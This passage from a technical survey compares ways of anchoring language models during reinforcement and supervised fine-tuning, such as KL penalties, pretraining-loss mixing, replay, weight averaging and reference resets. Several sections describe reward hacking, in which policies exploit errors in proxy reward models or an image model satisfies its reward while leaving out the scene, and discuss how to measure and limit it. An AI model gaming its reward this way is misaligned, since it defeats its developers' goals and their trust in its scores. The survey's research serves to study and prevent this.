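In a small test, Kaczér and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics. Without an anchor, accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three runs, rose from 66% to 91%. With a KL weight of 0.1 it rose to 88%, and with a weight of 1 it fell to 61%. Preventive steering stopped any improvement at the lower strength they tried and reduced accuracy to 38% at the higher one. In RL, the model learns from answers it writes while the evil direction is active, whereas in SFT the answers come from a fixed dataset.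 Alternating reward training with batches of ordinary examples did not harm accuracy, which was between 89% and 94% at every proportion tested. These runs rewarded correct, well-formatted answers, so they measure how much each anchor hinders learning, but not how well it protects a concept that the reward pushes against.

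## Pretraining loss and KL penalty compared in preference training

OpenAI began mixing pretraining loss into reinforcement learning while developing InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues added it because a KL penalty alone had not prevented the model from losing abilities (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

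About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then used PPO to train the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. A KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model, with $\beta = 0.02$, was meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

People preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's, but the new model scored lower on several standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an alignment tax and worried that it would give developers a reason to keep using unaligned models. To reduce it, they added PTX with $\gamma = 27.8$, using eight passages from GPT-3's training data for every answer the policy wrote.

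The table gives results for the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RL with KL penalty | RL with KL penalty and PTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

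PTX recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. It helped much less on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model with only the KL penalty 13.1, and the model with PTX 15.2. Both reading benchmarks measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A model that answers in full sentences can therefore score lower without understanding less, so part of the decline may be due to a change of style.

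### Why a larger KL weight didn't work

Ouyang and colleagues varied the weights on the pretraining loss (PTX) and the KL penalty in their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. When $\gamma$, the weight on PTX, was 20 or more, PTX reversed the declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, but only slightly at the value they chose, and human ratings hardly changed.

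They then removed PTX and raised $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward dropped significantly, and neither benchmark fully recovered. A penalty toward the fine-tuned model can't restore what fine-tuning has already damaged, but replacing that reference model with GPT-3 gave similar results.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two methods came from the pretraining data. The KL penalty acted on the model's answers to customers' prompts. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and only about 4.5% of the prompts asked the model to answer questions from a given text or extract information from it. A KL penalty on such data has little curvature in the directions that matter for translating French. Pretraining text covers many more kinds of writing than these prompts do.

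Some bias measurements in the same paper support this explanation. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in the social group they mention. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences and calculated the entropy, which is 1 bit when a model has no preference between them. These are the results for the largest models:

| Text before the sentence | GPT-3 | RL with KL penalty | RL with KL penalty and PTX |
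|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

At all three model sizes, PTX brought the entropy on bare sentences to within 0.004 of GPT-3's, but when the instruction preceded them, the entropy stayed at least 0.1 below GPT-3's. PTX thus seems to have restored predictions on text that resembles pretraining documents, but not on text that opens with an instruction. The evidence is only suggestive, because average entropies can match even when the preferences within individual pairs have changed.

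The same could happen to a concept. For example, PTX could preserve the role of the "being helped" representation in stories but not in conversations. Ouyang and colleagues measured only outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

PTX can also bring back behaviour that developers wanted to remove. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with misconceptions. The smallest GPT-3 model gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time. RL with a KL penalty raised this to 52%, but with PTX it was 29%. The largest model kept most of its gain, scoring 25% before RL, 75% with the KL penalty and 69% with PTX. One likely reason is that pretraining text repeats these misconceptions, so predicting it well means predicting them too.

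### Longer runs and noisier anchors

PTX may only have slowed the loss of abilities. In three runs of the smallest model at twice the usual length, DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The drop was small, but it continued while the anchor was active, so these runs failed the levelling-off test. A slow decline doesn't rule out a later collapse, since the English in Lu and colleagues' replay runs suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps.

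The amount of pretraining text also mattered, even at the same $\gamma$. With four passages per answer instead of eight, the model's next-token loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. Fewer passages make the anchor's gradient noisier, which the simple force calculation leaves out. The value of $\gamma$ alone is therefore not enough to determine how strongly a run protected prediction. Using eight passages per answer doubled training time compared with no PTX. In preliminary tests, using 32 passages led to better human ratings but made training several times longer.

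The KL penalty was still necessary when PTX was used. Human ratings were best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both at $\beta = 2$ and without the penalty. This is probably because PTX does little to stop a model from exploiting the reward model on the training prompts.

### Exploiting a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how well a KL penalty prevents such exploitation. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This gold model labeled the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then trained policies to raise a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

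The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the start.

Under the formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. Because KL grows with the square of $d$, a run that peaks at 10 nats loses its whole gain by about 74 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

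The fall happened because the policy began to write texts that the proxy scored inaccurately. Representation drift can't explain it, because the proxy was a separate, frozen network. A frozen concept readout can fail in the same way even if it passes a tracking test on the original texts, and a feature penalty wouldn't prevent this.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various weights, the gold score stopped changing earlier, but the score at any given KL divergence was the same. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence would have given a policy with an equal gold score.

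At a given KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized runs. This makes sense, because the penalty discourages changes that add KL divergence without earning reward. But their gold scores were no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

This is the closest behavioural test of whether a KL penalty holds a model in place or only slows it. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance it did not make the score a better measure of the goal. A developer without a gold score would still have to guess how far to let the policy move, by choosing either $\beta$ or when to stop.

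The finding may not hold under other conditions. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with one size of policy and one size of reward model, mostly at default settings, and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to those settings. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have shared errors that real people wouldn't make. The gold model's judgments were correct by definition, so the experiment left out cases where human raters are mistaken.

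*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It used GPT-4's judgments, rather than a gold reward model, to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

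Developers could also retrain the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a run were divided into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stayed the same and the distances added up, the gold score would increase by $b\,d \log k$. When the gold score peaks with a single reward model, it has risen by $b\,d$, so four stages over the same distance would multiply that gain by about 2.4. They didn't test this prediction, but it fits the experiment on harmfulness readouts, where refitting the readout during training worked much better than keeping it frozen.

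### A limit relative to the recent model

Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but couldn't explain why.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar limit to SFT. A training token stops contributing to the update once its probability is more than 1.28 times what it was under a recent copy of the model. Because the copy is also updated during training, a token's probability could still rise from 1% to 50% in about 16 updates of the copy, by our calculation.

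The models are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both trained on long solutions to mathematics problems. Each cell gives the score for Qwen, then for Llama. The middle column of scores shows the average of seven tests outside mathematics, including the instruction-following test in the last column.

| Training | Mathematics | Outside mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
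| None | 38.0 / 20.1 | 59.9 / 52.7 | 73.9 / 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 / 36.8 | 57.9 / 50.5 | 54.4 / 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 47.1 / 34.5 | 57.4 / 49.3 | 55.4 / 34.2 |
| Limited updates | 47.0 / 35.9 | 61.3 / 59.3 | 73.0 / 69.8 |
| Plain SFT first, then limited updates | 48.2 / 38.4 | 58.5 / 53.5 | 55.1 / 33.1 |

The KL penalty did almost nothing to preserve instruction following, while limited updates preserved most of it. Running plain SFT for a period first removed this benefit, which suggests that much of the damage happens early.

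The penalty had a weak effect here, but Elcock and colleagues found in 2026 that the same weight roughly halved the change in behaviour. They used smaller models and different training answers, so the best KL weight in one experiment does not reliably predict the best weight in another. Zhu and colleagues chose each model by its mathematics score, so the Qwen models they compared had trained for 700 steps with SFT, 900 with the KL penalty and 1,300 with limited updates. The limited updates therefore preserved more despite longer training.

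These results show that slowing change can be enough to protect abilities during a finite run. They don't explain Gao and colleagues' observation about overoptimization, because supervised training on fixed answers gives a model no reward to exploit.

### Replay, penalties and weight averaging

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider set of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. In the main experiments, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the answers a reward model scored highest, and the process was repeated. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

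The team tried stopping early, penalizing changes in the weights, restricting updates to a small set of added parameters, and penalizing changes in the output probabilities. All of these reduced forgetting, but they also lowered the reward. Nearly all gave a worse trade-off than weight averaging, which combines the models from before and after reward training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

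Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before reward training, $\theta$ is the weights afterwards, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the change that the averaged model keeps. Developers can try different values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

The quadratic approximation helps explain why averaging works. Halving every change to the model halves a reward gain that grows in proportion to distance, but it leaves only a quarter of an increase in prediction loss that grows with distance squared. In the same approximation, though, a penalty would do at least as well if its curvature matched the abilities the developer wanted to keep. Averaging may have outperformed the penalties because none of them had the right curvature. A penalty on weights, for example, treats every parameter as equally important.

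Replay gave a better trade-off than averaging on reading comprehension but a worse one on common-sense questions and translation. Lin and colleagues replayed at most about 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or 0.13% by our calculation, and they suggest that such a small sample underrepresents some abilities. This is consistent with the InstructGPT results, because Ouyang and colleagues compared PTX with a stronger KL penalty and didn't try averaging. Kaczér and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of replayed examples matters.

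In separate PPO runs, Lin and colleagues tested KL weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger weights reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave a much better trade-off. With weights below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and often produced refusals or unfinished sentences. Gao and colleagues ran PPO successfully without an explicit penalty. Chen and colleagues (2026), using GRPO and mostly checkable rewards, also found that removing a weak penalty usually made little difference. The need for a KL penalty therefore seems to depend heavily on the algorithm and the reward.

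Lin and colleagues also averaged different parts of the network separately. Averaging only the early layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They suggest that early layers compute basic features, such as the meanings of words, that many tasks share.

A concept readout may not benefit from weight averaging in the same way. A network's activations aren't a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model's activations can differ from the average of the two models' activations. A readout fitted on either of the two models could therefore fail on the averaged one, even if the averaged model has excellent benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues didn't test any readouts.

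### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

An ordinary KL penalty compares action probabilities, but a small change in actions can lead an agent into very different situations. Once the agent is there, staying may add almost no KL divergence, as with Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Long silences would keep adding to this penalty if they were rare under the base model.

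Their theory assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ under the reference policy. To see how this leads to a guarantee, express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The proxy $p$ then equals $r t + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, e$, where $t$ is the true reward and $e$ is an error uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy $\pi$ is at most the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two occupancy measures, $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Therefore

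$$r\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[t] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[p] - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Training to maximize the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1, the true reward must improve when the proxy reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

The $\chi^2$ divergence increases with the order-2 Rényi divergence, which Zhang and colleagues used to handle heavy-tailed rewards, so it also penalizes rare, extreme behaviour more than KL does. The bound also gives a principle for choosing the penalty's weight, unlike Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account.

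In every environment Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalizing the occupancy measure led to higher true reward than penalizing action probabilities. The $\chi^2$ version was less sensitive to its weight than the KL version and often achieved higher true reward. However, the method needs an extra network to estimate the divergence, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

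The guarantee depends on the proxy being a fixed function of what the agent does. A readout on a frozen copy of the model meets this condition, but a readout on the model being trained may not, because its scores for the same text can change. If drift reduced the correlation on the reference policy's texts from 0.8 to 0.5, the proxy would have to rise by 0.87 standard deviations instead of 0.6 to guarantee any improvement. A penalty weight set at the start of training would then be too small.

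## What anchors cost and save in capability in larger training runs

An anchor with too large a penalty weight can permanently limit how much reward the model earns, or only make it take longer to earn it. Running a reference model or training on old data also takes computing time and memory. Because most anchors resist all changes alike, they can prevent improvements as well as damage. Developers of large models usually choose anchors by their effect on test scores and stability. Their recipes show how much anchoring a training run can tolerate, but rarely include measurements of concept representations.

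Published comparisons often mix up lost reward and slower learning. Suppose the reward peaks at a distance of 1 from the base model, so the push weakens as the model approaches that point, and an anchor pulls back with a quarter of the strength:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1 - u) - 0.25\,u$$

The anchored model settles at $u = 0.8$. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from its peak, the model still gets 96% of the possible gain, because the reward is nearly flat near the top. It takes 13% longer than an unanchored model to get halfway to the peak. If both runs stop early, we can't tell from their scores how much of the gap more training would have closed.

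The permanent loss of capability from a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward relative to $\beta$. The earlier calculation for pass-or-fail rewards showed that when a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.05 or less should in theory barely reduce accuracy.

KL penalties can still cause problems in practice. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared GRPO with KL weights of $\beta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.04$. The smaller weight gave better scores on image classification (56.3 against 53.9), question answering (65.8 against 63.6) and locating objects (31.4 against 30.7), and a slightly worse score on a fourth test (57.2 against 57.8). With the larger weight, the model also wrote long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps before returning to normal. This looks more like instability than the effect of holding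 the model too close to its reference.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that the penalty is unnecessary for this kind of training. Preference training aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but learning to write long chains of reasoning can take a model far from that point anyway. The argument shows that a strong penalty would hinder this learning, but not that a model loses nothing without one.

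The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on mathematics problems. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and the full recipe reached 50%. Five changes, which the researchers added one after another, account for the difference:

| Change | Score after adding it |
|---|---|
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Letting unlikely tokens become more probable faster | 38% |
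| A gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| Giving every token equal weight | 42% |
| Skipping problems that the model always or never solves | 50% |

No row isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty. The scores also cover only mathematics, so they can't show whether the model lost other abilities.

DAPO removes the limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, but still limits how fast it changes, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* does. The limit on how much a token's probability can rise, relative to the model that wrote the answers, is usually 20%, and DAPO raises it to 28%.

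Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, see no need for a KL penalty when a program checks the answers. The penalty helps keep the policy close to the answers on which a learned reward model is accurate, but a checking program doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves away. They add that removing the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve performance. Their whole recipe reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model after 27 hours on eight GPUs, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty either.

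Omitting the reference model saves a moderate amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, a network needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and another four to learn from it. Writing an answer, processing it again for training and learning from it therefore take about eight operations per parameter for each token. Running the reference model adds two, or a quarter. It usually increases training time by less than that, because training often has to wait for a few very long answers to finish.

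Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to a reward from a concept readout. Like other learned rewards, a readout is reliable mainly on text that resembles its training examples, and they say the KL penalty helps in that situation.

Later recipes also omit the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in removing it. *DeepTool* (2026), which covers models that use software tools while reasoning, gives a training objective with a KL term, but its table of settings lists the term's weight as 0.0, so the run had no KL anchor despite the formula.

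### A small penalty and a reference that moves

NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends keeping a small KL penalty. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours, with $\beta = 0.0001$. Their model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and they think the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models that haven't been through SFT. DAPO and Liu et al. did start from base models, but DeepTool's recipe includes SFT and still has no penalty.

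In NVIDIA's comparison, plain GRPO without a penalty soon lost most of the variety in its answers. This is a problem because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. The penalty, DAPO's looser limit on rising probabilities, and a bonus for varied answers each reduced the loss of variety. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, only delayed it. The final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's limit.

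One possible reason such a small weight has an effect is that all correct answers earn the same reward, so chance can decide which of them becomes dominant. Among correct answers, the reward doesn't oppose a weak pull toward the reference's proportions, just as it didn't favour either meaning in Jacob and colleagues' game with coloured buttons.

The NVIDIA team also found that the KL term could grow to dominate the loss and slow learning. When progress stopped or scores fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimizer's stored state, which carries information from earlier updates into later ones. Replacing the reference removes the pull that had built up toward the old one, so the model can keep changing.

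This limits the drift in each stage but not the total. If every stage reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, the policy after $n$ stages is

$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{n\, r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. So $n$ stages at weight $\beta$ end at the same point as one stage at weight $\beta/n$. The table applies this to the earlier example of an answer with a base probability of 0.0001 and a reward advantage of 10, using $\beta = 2$.

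| Stage | Probability of the answer | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats | 0.06 nats |
| 2 | 69% | 2.3 nats | 5.7 nats |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.4 nats | 9.2 nats |

In the third stage, the model diverges little from that stage's reference, though by then it is 9.2 nats from the original model. Even the sum of the divergences measured within the three stages is only 2.7 nats. A developer with a readout fitted on the original model would need to keep measuring divergence from that model and testing the readout across every reset.

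The evidence that resets help comes from a training recipe in which many things changed. When the team simply extended the first run, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. But each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, and the eight runs also introduced new data, different rewards, more samples per prompt and longer answers. The final model gained 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

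The researchers also recommend a reset after a sudden rise in KL divergence. A developer who relies on a concept readout has reason to check the model before resetting, because a reset makes the changed model the new reference.

### Different strengths for different tasks

DeepSeek sets the penalty separately for each domain. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), domains benefit from different strengths, and a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The company doesn't tie this to the reliability of the reward, but the pattern fits Liu and colleagues' argument, since DeepSeek rewards reasoning and tool use with fixed rules and uses a language model to grade general tasks against written criteria.

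DeepSeek also changed how training estimates the penalty. Both NVIDIA's recipe and Elcock and colleagues' RLVR runs used $s - 1 - \log s$, where $s$ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the trained model's. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5, the trained model gives it one in a million, and the trained model samples it anyway. Then $s$ is 500,000, and the penalty raises the token's log-probability with a gradient of about $500{,}000\,\beta$. Even at $\beta = 0.0001$ this is 50, while the gradient from the reward is typically around 1.

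DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. This ratio starts at 1, but multiplying by it changes the derivative, which reduces the force to $\beta \ln 500{,}000$, or about $13\beta$. Such rare tokens may explain some of NVIDIA's sudden rises in KL divergence. The corrected estimate also gives the gradient of the standard KL penalty, while the uncorrected one does not, so two recipes with the same $\beta$ can anchor a model quite differently.

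DeepSeek's recipe also included several other new ways to stabilize training, so its overall results don't measure the value of this correction. One was to ignore low-scoring answers that had become much less likely under the current model. DeepSeek also trains on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single RL stage, which the company says avoids the forgetting that often occurs when a model is trained on them in separate stages. So even where the KL penalty is weak, the other tasks in the mix constrain the model, much as replay would.

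*Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, which also went through a joint RL stage. According to a published summary, the team added an auxiliary PTX loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples to keep the model from forgetting them. InstructGPT's PTX loss used general pretraining text. A curated set concentrates the anchor on examples people consider valuable, but it may leave out concepts nobody thought to include.

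### Image models with and without a penalty

Researchers can train an image model on one score and judge its pictures by others, which makes a penalty's drawbacks and benefits easier to see. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. One reward measures whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and the other measures whether the requested text is legible. Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO to image models, and CRD is the paper's own method. The last two columns give separate models' estimates of an image's visual appeal and how much people would like it.

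| Reward | Training | Task score | Visual appeal | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | None | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Objects | Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Objects | CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 |
| Text | None | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
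| Text | CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 |

The penalty lowered Flow-GRPO's task score by at most 0.01. It recovered much of the lost visual appeal and raised the preference score above the original model's. The table gives only final scores, so it can't show how much the penalty slowed learning.

In the researchers' tests of CRD, smaller penalty weights made the reward rise faster, while larger ones usually produced better-looking images. To get some of the speed back, they multiplied the weight by each image's reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. The penalty then barely constrains poor images and is strongest on high-scoring ones, where the model is most likely to be exploiting flaws in the reward.

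CRD also uses a second reference that follows the model during training. When this reference moved quickly, the model learned faster, but its divergence from the original became large and unstable. In the text task, the model eventually produced plain words on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but left out the rest of the scene. CRD penalizes divergence from the original model to limit this kind of drift over the whole run.

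Staying close to the original model helps only if that model is good. People normally run diffusion models with guidance, an adjustment during sampling that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. CRD trains without guidance to save time, which makes the original model much weaker. Zhu and colleagues warn that a strong penalty toward this weaker version would lower image quality, so they use the guided version as the reference. The anchor then also trains the model to produce better images. With the objects reward, CRD's visual appeal score ended slightly above the original model's.

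CRD needed little extra memory in this case. It trains small sets of added weights on top of one frozen network, so the current model, the sampler and both references can share most of their parameters.

### A reference that has already forgotten something

Language models that go through SFT before RL can have a similar problem with their reference. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked models on tasks that differed from their training data. Performance on these tasks often peaked early in SFT and then declined, although the models kept improving on familiar ones. The team then trained models on mathematics with the DAPO algorithm. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

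| Test | Early SFT peak | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Instruction following | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |

RL recovered about 85% of the average capability loss but almost none of the loss in instruction following. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it recovered only 36% of the average capability loss.

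A KL penalty toward the model at the end of SFT would have discouraged this recovery. A penalty toward the early peak might have encouraged it, at the risk of slowing progress on mathematics. The experiments didn't compare these references, but they suggest that developers should test several SFT checkpoints when choosing a reference instead of just taking the last one.

In a card game the team studied in more detail, RL helped the recovery only when the SFT model already solved about 40% to 80% of the familiar problems. Outside this range, the model's answers were too often all correct or all wrong to give RL a useful signal.

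Jin and colleagues found that the main directions of the weight matrices rotated during both the forgetting and the recovery, while the strengths of those directions stayed almost constant. They didn't test whether a frozen readout would still have worked.

### Skills that pay off late

An anchor can also increase the reward a model eventually reaches. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes the classic example, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, which first learned to imitate human players from about 70,000 hours of online video. The agent was then trained with RL to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, with a reward for each item along the way. Skilled players take more than 20 minutes to make this tool.

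To make the pickaxe, the agent has to cut wood, make simple tools, mine stone and iron, and smelt the iron in a furnace before it can mine diamonds. Early in RL it rarely gets far enough to use a furnace, so the reward does not reinforce what it learned about furnaces from the videos. Learning to cut wood faster also changes the parameters that store this knowledge and can erase it.

OpenAI added a KL loss between the agent and the frozen pretrained policy to prevent this. The best agent, which also had extra training on the early part of the game, reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without the KL loss, the same agent stopped improving after 100,000 episodes, having learned only to collect wood and make planks, sticks and crafting tables.

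In this case the penalty prevented far more loss of capability than it caused. But it could only preserve skills the agent was already reasonably likely to use. Even with the KL loss, an agent trained without the extra training got as far as making a furnace but never learned to smelt iron. The team thinks this is because the pretrained model was too unlikely to smelt iron in the first place.

Later agents, such as Dreamer 4, have obtained diamonds without this kind of fine-tuning. The problem of skills that are rewarded late still matters for language models, because a model may need an ability, or a concept that matters only in a long task, well before the reward begins to reinforce it.

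### How much old data is enough

Replay requires extra training on old examples, but it may not have to reduce performance on the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large enough model should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, as long as the loss includes both. In the paper's supervised fine-tuning experiments, the model generated its own replay data, so the researchers didn't need to store any examples. Adding these data eliminated forgetting.

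The result depends on the conditions. All the methods used a small learning rate, $10^{-5}$, to limit forgetting from the start. The researchers also found that how much a model forgets depends on its capacity, the dataset's size and the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning.

The share of old data a run needs depends on whether the old and new examples conflict. If both sets contain the same prompts with different answers, and 5% of the training examples are old, next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the old answer 5% of the time, so training removes most of the old behaviour. If the prompts differ, a model with enough capacity can learn the right answers to both sets, and a small share of old data can preserve the old behaviour completely. This may be why a 5% share of ordinary examples removed most of the general misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, where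 the harmful training data covered only narrow subjects.

RL can also produce the data for supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers from an RL-trained model, and the new model matched the RL model's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. Chen and colleagues also found that SFT on answers produced during RL substantially reduced forgetting. DeepSeek uses a related method at a much larger scale. It trains a specialist model for each domain with RL, then trains a single general model on the specialists' answers. The general model performs only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closes the gap.

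These findings may not carry over to a reward that favours changing a concept representation. Many prompts rely on the same representation, so such a reward can conflict with old data even when none of the RL prompts appear in that data. A proportion of old data that prevents forgetting in SFT could therefore be too small with such a reward.
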